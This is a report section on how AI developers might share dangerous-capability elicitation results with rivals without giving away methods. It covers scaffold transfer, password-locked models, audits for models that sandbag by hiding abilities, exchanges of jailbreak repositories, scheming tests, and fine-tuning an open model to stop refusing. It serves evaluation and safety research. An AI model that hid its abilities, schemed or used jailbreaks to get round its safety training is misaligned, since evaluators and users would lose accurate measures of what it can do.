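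A reader checks a claim of this kind mainly by comparing labour and skill. Redwood Research's example compares a team of 100 full-time contractors with the likely pool of lone attackers. A company could disclose the size and experience of its team without describing the scaffold. The bound goes out of date as techniques improve, so the company has to repeat the test. Its testers and the attackers can both use methods published by the open-source community, which keeps the comparison fair. Neither group can use a rival's secret method unless somebody steals or rediscovers it. Withholding methods therefore weakens this kind of bound less than it weakens an estimate of everything the model can do. The comparison fails if the attacker is a state with its own engineers, or if the company releases the weights and anyone can work on them for years.

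### A ladder of disclosure

A company can choose from several levels of detail between a bare result and a full account of the method. The table lists them in rough order of how much they reveal.

| What the company discloses | What a reader can judge | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the model crossed a threshold on this test | That the ability is within reach, if the model passed |
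| Score | How far the model was from the threshold | How good the elicitation was, if the rival can run the model itself |
| Score with baseline | How much elicitation added | That techniques worth that many points exist |
| Effort spent | Whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker might | Roughly what its own search would cost |
| Analysis of failures | Whether the remaining failures look fixable | The model's weak points, and some of the problems worth fixing |
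| Transcripts | Whether the testers sorted failures honestly | Prompts, tool calls and order of work, enough to rebuild much of the scaffold |
| Scaffold code | Whether the result can be reproduced | The technique itself, ready to run |
| Fine-tuning data | Whether training overlapped with the test | Material for training its own model |

An existing reporting standard covers much of this range. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out what developers should report about their biology and chemistry benchmarks. At a minimum, a developer lists its elicitation methods, including how it prompted the model, how it sampled answers and whether it used tools, a scaffold or fine-tuning. For full credit, it describes them in detail, including the fine-tuning dataset, how it designed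 its prompts and the limits on tokens or time.

The standard includes sample text for an imaginary model that scores 47.3% with its standard setup and 52.6% with a better scaffold. Longer time and token limits, together with taking the best of five answers, raise the score to 63.7%. Even without prompts or code, a rival can see that the scaffold added about 5 points and the extra resources about 11. The rival would then know to start with longer limits and repeated attempts, which are the easiest things to copy. Breaking the gain down by component therefore reveals more of the technique, but it also helps safety researchers see which conditions make a model dangerous.

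Effort is safer to disclose. The sample text reports six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, with 120 hours of help from outside specialists. A reader can compare that with the effort an attacker could manage. A rival learns how much work a similar attempt would take, and may decide that it is too much.

An analysis of failures is useful to both safety teams and competitors. Suppose developer A reports that its agent still fails because it forgets what it learned earlier in a long attack. A safety team elsewhere learns that a better way to manage long tasks could suddenly make the agent much more dangerous. A competitor learns this too, along with a weakness in A's product that it can mention to customers. A could leave out the fixes it made and describe only the remaining failures, which would protect its methods but not its reputation.

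Sharing transcripts adds the most to what a rival learns about the technique. Transcripts record what the scaffold sent to the model and what came back, so a competent engineer can read the standing instructions, see when the scaffold condensed its notes and work out how it chose between attempts. Rebuilding the scaffold would still take effort, but the engineer would no longer have to search for a design that works. Scaffold code removes most of the remaining work. Fine-tuning data comes last because a rival could use it to improve its own model, and because data for a hacking or biology test may include solved examples that would help an attacker. Readers have a legitimate interest in whether the data contained solutions to the test tasks, but a company can state that without sharing the data.

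If METR's review needs transcripts and the proposed line forbids sharing them with rivals, someone other than a rival has to read them. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends the same arrangement for elicitation details, which it suggests companies may leave out for fear of helping attackers or giving away something valuable.

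A trusted outside reviewer can help even without seeing everything. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) the answers raised METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Under a similar arrangement, rivals would receive a score and the reviewer's opinion of it. They would have to trust the reviewer's skill, since a reviewer who doesn't know the best techniques can't notice that a company failed to use them.

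### When a published gap starts a search

A finding can speed up a competitor just by showing that a technique exists, without describing it. In an invented example, a rival thinks there is a 0.2 chance that some technique would add 40 points to its model's score on a programming test. Searching for it would take staff time and computing power that could be worth 10 points if used elsewhere. If a search always finds the technique when there is one, the expected gain is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, less than the 10 given up, so the rival does not search.

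Then another company publishes a baseline of 20 and an elicited score of 60. The rival now puts the chance at 0.9, so the expected gain rises to 36 points, and the rival searches.

The rival searches whenever its estimate is above 10/40, or 0.25. News that raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.2, or from 0.5 to 0.9, doesn't change its decision. A disappointing result can also stop the rival from searching. If its estimate was 0.3 and it then heard that a strong team had gained almost nothing after months of work, the estimate might drop to 0.1, and the expected gain would fall from 12 points to 4.

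The example generously assumes that the rival's search will succeed and that the technique will work as well on the rival's own model. Suppose the rival doubts both, and expects to gain only a fraction *f* of the 40 points if the technique exists. If it puts the probability that the technique exists at 0.9, it will search only if 36*f* is more than 10, so *f* must be above about 0.28. It would take experiments to find out whether techniques transfer that well between models.

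On a dangerous-capability test, the same news is also a safety warning, because a rival that learns of a 40-point gap has reason to suspect that its own scores are far too low. The search that improves its product would also correct its safety assessment. If the first company publishes only the 60, rivals lose some of this warning, since they might attribute the high score to a better model.

A common reply is that rivals already know. If the rival had started with an estimate of 0.8, the expected gain would have been 32 points and it would have been searching before anyone published anything. Some evidence supports this. In 2024 METR, working outside the large developers, could already list improvements it expected their agents to have, including better use of images and more computing time spent on choosing each action. The sample report by McCaslin and colleagues lists techniques that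 any developer would recognise, such as looking up scientific databases, asking the model to reason step by step and telling it to act as a senior scientist.

However, METR was describing what it expected and had not checked what each company knew. The reply is also stronger for the broad claim that better scaffolds help than for the size of a particular gain. Every developer would have agreed that tools might improve GPT-4 Turbo's hacking, but few would have expected gains as large as Project Naptime's, which Shah and colleagues put at up to twentyfold. A developer who sees a number like that learns where a large gain is possible. The developer learns most when the model is unreleased, because it cannot buy access and measure the gain itself.

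## Experiments on the gains from elicitation and their transfer between models

A competitor that hears of a large elicitation gain has to guess how much of it would transfer to its own model. In the invented example of a 40-point gain, searching for the technique was worthwhile only if more than about 0.28 of the gain transferred. Researchers have measured elicitation gains since 2023, and several studies in 2026 tested how techniques transfer from one model to another. Nearly all of these studies used published techniques, so they are only indirect evidence about the ones companies keep secret.

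### Gains measured in training compute

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a hacking test are not the same achievement, which makes techniques hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on the main training run to get the same improvement, and named the answer the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C* and then adds a technique. If a plain model of the same family would need compute *C*′ to match the result, then

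compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Google trained one version of its PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and another with 540 billion, both on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a few examples with the reasoning written out, improved the smaller model's performance on a set of maths word problems more than switching to the larger model would have. The gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least 540 / 62, or about 9. The technique required no extra training, but the longer answers made the model up to ten times as expensive to run.

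Most of the techniques analysed had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20, which is where the usual "five to twenty times" comes from. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. A rival that learned such a technique would get the equivalent of a much larger model with little extra compute.

The figures are rough, though. Davidson and colleagues took results from the papers that introduced each technique rather than running their own experiments, so their sample left out techniques that failed. The gains were also narrow. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions, even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. It gained nothing significant on translation, despite having a translation tool.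 The chain-of-thought gain was smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with more recent models.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a better scaffold is equivalent to a bigger model. The researchers let each system attempt every task many times and counted the tasks it solved at least once. In a test of identifying the criminal charges that fit a legal case, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, with an automatically optimised scaffold, beat the six-times-larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points on a single attempt. By the eleventh attempt the larger model had overtaken it, and after 64 attempts the larger model had solved 60% of the cases and the smaller one 56%. Without the optimised scaffold, the smaller model reached 53%. Most of the scaffold's advantage came from cases that the plain version could already solve some of the time.

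Scaffolds helped more when they changed what information the model could retrieve. On one question about who produced a film, the plain scaffold searched for the wrong thing and never retrieved the relevant page in 128 runs. The optimised one retrieved it in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. Even so, on the hardest questions in that test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored between 71% and 73% after 128 attempts with the optimised scaffolds, compared with 71% without them and 78% for a plain model four times the size.

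How much this matters for safety depends on the attacker. Someone who can easily retry a task and recognise success may get nearly as far with a plain scaffold and many attempts, but someone who will trip an alarm at the first failed intrusion needs the reliability that a good scaffold adds. The finding also suggests that a company could share a model's score after a hundred attempts with a plain public scaffold. This would disclose no technique, and on some tasks the score would come close to the private scaffold's.

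To avoid testing techniques on tasks their inventors favoured, METR (2024) assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions, and used none of them in developing its agents. It then ran successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The model solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training, and the version released in June 2023 solved 30%. This improvement was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

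METR then added tools to the scaffold for browsing, editing files and reading images, and finally a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but each figure had an uncertainty of about six points, so the rise was not statistically significant, despite what METR called nontrivial effort. METR also tried two open-source agents, which did noticeably worse than its simplest scaffold with the same model.

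The result suggests that most of the easy gain came from the developer's own post-training, which competitors can use through the product but cannot see. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds add little, because METR tried a limited set of techniques, could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and expected substantial room for improvement to remain. METR's tasks also did not specifically test dangerous abilities. OpenAI had presumably tuned the model for ordinary work, so there might have been more left to elicit on a hacking or biology test.

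### What fine-tuning recovers

When fine-tuning elicits an ability, it can be unclear whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. Researchers can check this with *password-locked models*, which hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password, because they know in advance how well the model can perform. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned them on correct answers without using the password.

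When the task called for a long answer, a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from one subject often unlocked the others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

Poor-quality examples recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. Code criticism stayed well below the hidden level even with good examples. When no correct answers are available but a grader can recognise one, researchers can instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its successes. This worked for programming but failed for mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak one, because it almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Small models locked from the start of training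 needed two to four times as many examples as those locked afterwards.

The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic later made the test adversarial. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify those. Using prompting, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Yet training on one correct example from the actual test restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability, while examples from other tests did not work. Training on the correct example sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

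Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked on purpose may be easier to unlock than models that come to hide abilities in other ways. Neither study covers the gains from tools or scaffolds, and both tested abilities that people or other models could already demonstrate. If a new model can do something that no available expert can, nobody can write a correct example of it.

Fine-tuning of this kind is an easy case for a company deciding what to disclose, because the procedure is public and a rival learns nothing new from the statement "we trained the model on 50 correct answers from the same test". The answers themselves are scarce. In biology, expert solutions to laboratory problems may be worth withholding because attackers could use them, rather than for competitive reasons.

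### Scores that were far too low

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, showed in 2024 that published hacking scores could fall far below what models can achieve. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 security puzzles written for high-school students. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, and took this as a sign of low hacking ability. Another group later solved 72 of 100 with GPT-4-era models and specially designed interactive tools. Palisade's Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) then solved 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*.

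The team used only common techniques. Their agent wrote out its reasoning before each action, made a plan partway through, had common software installed, could take more steps, and got five attempts. Removing any one of these improvements lowered the score by between 3 and 10 points, so no single one explains the difference. The team's scores climbed steadily over several weeks.

The four scores are not strictly comparable. Palisade used newer models, mainly GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning, and it left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. Dropping those puzzles raises the score by itself. When the team reran GPT-4 with the original agent, it solved 40 of the remaining 85, or 47%. But GPT-4o solved only 30% with the original agent, so the newer model does not account for most of the rise. Some of the answers may also have been in the models'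 training data, since the agent occasionally submitted the solution to a different puzzle. A follow-up experiment did not settle how much this mattered.

A company that had received only the 29% in an exchange of findings would have been badly misled. The gap between DeepMind's score and Palisade's was not due to any rival's trade secret, since the techniques were already in the literature. A list of what the testers had tried would have helped, because a reader could have seen which ordinary steps were missing.

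Palisade's next study, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), had outsiders do the elicitation by opening AI tracks at two hacking competitions, one with 400 teams and one with 8,000. AI entries finished in the top 5% of the first and the top 10% of the second, and the prizes totaled $7,500. The agents could reliably solve challenges that took a typical human participant up to an hour. Petrov and Volkov propose such bounties as a regular supplement to in-house testing.

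The competition had no earlier score to beat, and the entrants chose their own models and scaffolds, so the study can't separate the models' contribution from the entrants'. It still shows that good elicitation can be bought cheaply. A bounty could also fit the proposed line quite well, because the organiser can pay for a verified result and let the winner keep the method.

### Moving scaffolds from one model to another

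To say how well a technique travels, let *X* be the model on which somebody developed technique *T*, let *Y* be another model, and let *T*₀ be the plain starting point. In the notation used earlier for scores,

transfer = [*S*(*Y*, *T*) − *S*(*Y*, *T*₀)] / [*S*(*X*, *T*) − *S*(*X*, *T*₀)]

A transfer of 1 means the second model gains as much as the first, 0 means it gains nothing, and a negative value means the technique hurts.

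Most of the evidence concerns scaffolds, which researchers in this area call harnesses, and most of it comes from programs that design them automatically. A model reads the records of failed runs, edits the scaffold's code, tests the new version and starts again. In ADAS, an early approach, the agent doing the editing did not change. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) let the agent rewrite itself as well, and kept an archive of old versions to branch from. Over about two weeks and 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

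The researchers then put other models into the finished scaffold. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23% to 33%, a transfer of 10 / 30, or about 0.33. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 19% to 59.5%, a transfer of about 1.35. Both exceed the 0.28 needed to make the search worthwhile in the invented example.

But the weak initial scaffold exaggerates the gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a better model than its predecessor, so its score of 19% in that scaffold mostly reflects how poor the scaffold was. According to a survey of the field, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the same model scores 52.8% with a minimal public scaffold. The two figures come from different selections of tasks, but they suggest that a developer with a decent scaffold would have gained about 7 points from the new one, not 40. Transfer studies generally have this problem, because they measure the gain over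 a bare scaffold and rival developers don't use bare scaffolds.

Five studies from 2026 repeated the exercise with newer models, applying the scaffold to each new model without further tuning. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) and *HarnessCompass* (2026) started from GPT-5.4, *MemoHarness* (2026) from GPT-5.3-Codex, *AutoSaddler* (2026) from Claude Opus 4.6, and *Harness^2* (2026) from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives some of their results, which are comparable only within a row because the tests differ.

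| Study | Scaffold tuned on | Moved to | Plain score (%) | Score with the moved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1 | 69.4 |
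| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| *Harness^2* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | 58.5 | 75.8 |

Every model in the table improved, but the gains varied widely within single studies. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the scaffold added 7.3 points to GPT-5.4 at the reasoning setting used for tuning. It added 10.1 to DeepSeek's model, a transfer of about 1.4, but only 2.3 to GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings, a transfer of about 0.3. The *Harness^2* scaffold added 17.3 points on programming to GLM-5, a Chinese model, but only 0.3 to Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.6 to Claude Opus 4.8. If that pattern holds, a leading developer's scaffold would help a lagging competitor most and another leader very little.

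Each of these papers promotes a new design method, and a good transfer result helps promote it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* tested transfer between models on the same benchmark it had used for tuning, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks. *HarnessCompass* was more careful to test on tasks outside the tuning set, and its gain there was still 3.4 points. In *AutoSaddler*, scaffolds from two competing methods gained only 1.4 and 0.2 points after the same transfer between models. *MemoHarness* notes that gains across several companies' models suggest, but do not prove, that the scaffold had learned more than the quirks of one model.

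The main evidence against easy transfer comes from *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and Amazon. They tuned ten scaffolds with a small model on software repairs, then moved them to two other models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The average transfer was close to zero, and with DeepSeek, eight of the ten did worse than the untuned scaffold. However, there was not much to transfer, because the five main methods had gained only about half a point to four points on the original model, which is hard to tell from noise.

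One scaffold was an exception, raising Qwen3-Coder from 14% to 21%. In the plain scaffold, the model wrote its code changes through the command line and repeatedly made errors with punctuation that the command line treats specially. The tuned scaffold gave it a proper editing tool. These errors had ended the original run in all eight tasks that went from failure to success. Wang and colleagues concluded that fixes for errors common to many models transfer, while fixes for one model's habits do not. The common errors match METR's idea of a spurious failure, which almost any competent team would repair, so the parts of a scaffold that transfer may be the least worth keeping secret.

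Transfer between kinds of task was worse. When Wang and colleagues took the same ten scaffolds from software repairs to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, all ten scored below the plain scaffold. But *Darwin Godel Machine* reported that an agent developed on one programming benchmark doubled the starting score on another. These results support the commercial reason for secrecy, which assumes that a scaffold built for a hacking test would also improve a product, only where the two kinds of work are very similar.

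The tools, notes and working rules that the designing agent had built up for diagnosing failures and checking repairs did carry over in *VERSE*. With them, it found a better Terminal-Bench scaffold in one round than any of the fixed designers found in two. The evidence is thinner for transfer between models, where one agent that started again with inherited notes ended up below the plain scaffold. Still, a company worried about competitors might have more reason to guard its procedure for finding good scaffolds than any finished scaffold, and it could lose less by describing a finished one to a safety partner than the proposed line implies.

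### Moving prompts and fine-tuned models

Prompts transfer between models less reliably than scaffolds do. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks and then tested them on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. The prompts usually helped, though less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the originals. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gave each model a prompt tuned for another model and found an average change of −1.4 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. About 90% of individual answers stayed the same.

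Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 transfers of a prompt from one model to another, of which 31 improved the score and 16 lowered it. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. A prompt tuned for a weaker model, Jev, improved all seven. A company that publishes the size of its gain therefore tells competitors little about whether its prompt would help them, and the prompts with the largest gains may transfer least well.

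A fine-tuned model learns to work in a particular scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) trained a model and developed its scaffold together. In a different scaffold, the version trained on example solutions did no better than the original model on Terminal-Bench, solving about 18 of 89 tasks. On a set of software repairs, it solved 24.7% in a third-party scaffold and 35.0% in its own. Someone who obtained the training data without the scaffold would have missed much of the benefit.

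Developers can train this dependence away. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with a wide variety of tools and formats, then ran it in eight scaffold configurations, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities carried over well. The company considers this result consistent with the varied training, but it ran no comparison to show the cause. A model trained this way would also be better able to use a competitor's scaffold, so a company whose rivals train like this has more reason to withhold its scaffolds.

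### Do scaffolds matter less for newer models?

If better models depend less on scaffolds, the dispute over sharing scaffolds will shrink by itself. The figures collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* suggest that better models do depend less on them. On the same programming benchmark, GPT-4o scored from 23% to 39% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73% and 78%. But the comparison mixes two versions of Opus and uses scores from different teams. The Opus scores are also near the top of the benchmark, where scaffolds have less room to make a difference.

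METR (2026) ran a more direct comparison. People had doubted its time-horizon estimates because it used two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, instead of the products companies had built for their own models. ReAct is a plain loop of action and result. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and has other copies of the model rate them. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It then repeatedly resampled the results to see how firm they were. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the estimate.

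This is partly because companies build these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks have no human user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help to someone who wasn't there. METR's own setup was also unpolished in places, and it tested only two models. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the choice of scaffold still mattered, even though extensive engineering for one product line didn't help here.

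Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting any data that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to their scaffolds. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that need browsing, calculation and file reading. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, scores for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, a larger gap than for the smaller Claude models. The gap for GPT-5.5 was about 6 points. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, and Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan probably adds more when the model can't reason at length.

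In a larger comparison, *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks and measured how much each model's pass rate varied with the scaffold. When a good but imperfect result counted as a pass, better models varied much less (a rank correlation of −0.73 between average score and variation). When only a perfect result counted, there was little relationship (+0.16). A strong model may do a decent job in any scaffold and still need the right one to get everything correct. The stricter standard is often the relevant one for a multi-step cyberattack, where one mistake can end the attempt.

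The best scaffold also changed for four of the five models in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) when the researchers switched to another collection of tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tested models on improving other agents, using both their own company's scaffold and a shared one. The shared scaffold won 11 of 20 comparisons and the company's own won 9, with large differences in both directions. So a company that tells a rival which scaffold worked best for its model reveals little that the rival can use without testing, but gives the rival's safety team a reason to try several.

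None of these experiments includes a scaffold that a company has never released. Claude Code and Codex are public products, and automatically designed scaffolds are limited to what a few weeks of search can find. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* comes closest to measuring the private ones. It notes that the scores developers report for Claude and Gemini models on programming tests exceed the best open-source results by 2 to 4 points, and attributes the difference to choices such as prompts, selection among several answers and extra computing power. However, outsiders have worked hardest to catch up in programming, so a company's private advantage in biology or in week-long autonomous work could be much larger.

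## What developers and evaluators have shared in practice

The public record of what companies have shared with each other and with outside evaluators is some evidence of how they treat the techniques they keep private. Experiments with published scaffolds can't provide that evidence. The proposed line, under which rivals would share results but not techniques, describes only part of normal practice.

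### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, every member company of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information with the others (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum had spent a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to determine what they could share and what legal protection they needed. Sharing is voluntary, stays among the members, and concerns severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

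The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model's safety or security, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Threats are attempts to break into models or tamper with them, and members may tell each other who is attacking and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as developing chemical weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human direction.

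These categories sort information by the kind of danger, and can include both findings and methods. A company that told its rivals its new model could break into a certain kind of network would be reporting a capability of concern and sharing an elicitation finding. A jailbreak is both a vulnerability and an elicitation method, because it gets past the refusals that hide a model's skill and testers can try it on the next model.

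Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks in bulk. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had successfully shared the information the agreement covers, and gave security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols" as examples. Companies had therefore already crossed the proposed line as it is usually worded. They had little to lose, because no customer pays for a jailbreak, and a company that shares its own may get others in return, which it needs to test its defences. Before the agreement, the Forum had also helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

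Members also used the agreement to work on dual-use prompts, which might come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. They produced documents on how models should respond and datasets for evaluating them. This resembles Christiano's suggestion that developers share test tasks.

Much less is public about what developers have shared on capabilities. None of the exchanges the Forum gave as examples involved a capability result. The Forum did not say how many reports there were, which companies sent them, which models they concerned, or whether they included scores. Its statement is consistent with anything from monthly exchanges of measured ceilings to a single vague warning from one company.

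For jailbreaks and similar attacks, the Forum wrote that members may share "information and artifacts", and an artifact could be a working prompt or a piece of code. For capabilities of concern, it mentioned only information. This weakly suggests that companies hand over working attacks but only describe dangerous capabilities, which would be close to the proposed line in the area where it matters most. But the Forum was giving examples, not quoting contract terms, and "information about capabilities" could include how testers elicited them.

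Because sharing is voluntary, a company that hears nothing from a rival can't tell whether the rival found no dangerous ability or found one and kept quiet. The proposal would be more useful with a duty to report certain findings, such as a model crossing a threshold, but the Frontier Model Forum has announced no such duty. Its current page on the scheme, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists the same three categories as in 2025. For 2026, the Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with non-member developers and to distribute some tools too sensitive to publish.

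### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the most detailed public example of sharing between rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models in the summer of 2025. Both published their results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public API that paying developers use.

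The arrangement resembled one that the proposed line would allow, in which company A runs its technique on company B's model and passes on the result. The two companies went further and published their results.

However, the two companies were measuring how models behave, not the limits of what they can do. OpenAI tested whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user contradicts them, resists jailbreaks, makes up facts, or schemes, meaning that it deceives people to pursue its own aims. OpenAI said it wanted to explore the kinds of worrying behaviour models might attempt, not to estimate how likely real harm was. Neither company learned from the exercise how close an unreleased model was to helping someone build a weapon, which is the kind of finding the proposal mainly concerns.

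The exercise does show that companies will publish unflattering findings about each other. OpenAI reported that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The embarrassment was limited because all of these models were already on sale, so anyone could have run similar tests, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 shortly before the results came out.

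OpenAI also published some details of its methods that affect how to interpret the scores. In one test, it replayed to Claude long conversations that human testers had used to get particular OpenAI models to break their instructions. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI had expected because the testers had designed the attacks for its own models. Attacks designed for Claude might have produced a different ranking.

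Other details also affected how the models compared. On the scheming tests, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off, so a reader who did not know the setting could have ranked the models wrongly. On one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI disclosed these details in a few sentences, without obvious commercial harm.

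OpenAI tested Anthropic's models with internal tools and published samples of its attacks. One asks for an acrostic poem whose first letters spell out a secret password. The samples show what kind of pressure the model was under, but another team could not rerun a whole test from them. Anthropic may have seen more than other readers, because OpenAI's prompts had to pass through Anthropic's servers. Whether Anthropic could look at them, or did, is not public.

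Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Petri is meant to expose bad behaviour and does not make a model more capable, so it gives competitors a safety test but little that would improve their products. OpenAI concluded that more general scaffolding and common standards would make later exercises easier, and that independent evaluators could be especially helpful there.

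### A published ceiling with an outlined method

OpenAI came closer to the proposed line in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. Anyone can train such models further, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, giving it a web browser for biology and both a browser and a command line for hacking. In both areas, they used OpenAI's own training system for reasoning models.

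OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss model with o3, which it had placed below its High threshold. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others, and it was about level with o3 on tests that SecureBio ran with OpenAI. Its hacking scores rose by an amount within the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI released the model but not the fine-tuned versions.

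The paper reports its finding in detail but describes the training only at a high level. Wallace and colleagues explained that a full recipe could help attackers, and they judged that the value of openness outweighed the remaining risk. They gave only safety as a reason, but OpenAI would also have a commercial reason to keep the full details private, since the researchers used what they called its most effective internal reinforcement learning techniques.

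Even an outline of the method is informative, partly because the researchers reported what failed. For hacking, they tried training on successful examples and having the model choose among several possible next steps. Neither these nor other attempts added more than four points. Knowing which ideas did not work saves a rival some effort. The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought needing so many attempts would deter attackers trying to stay hidden on live systems. A safety team can learn from this which kinds of attacker to worry about.

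To judge how firm this ceiling is, a reader of the model card would have to take on trust its description of the effort as "robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". The paper is more informative. It lists reasons why the tests might have fallen short, including small training sets that left some skills out, simple scaffolds, and the possibility that further training on documents removed earlier would restore dangerous knowledge.

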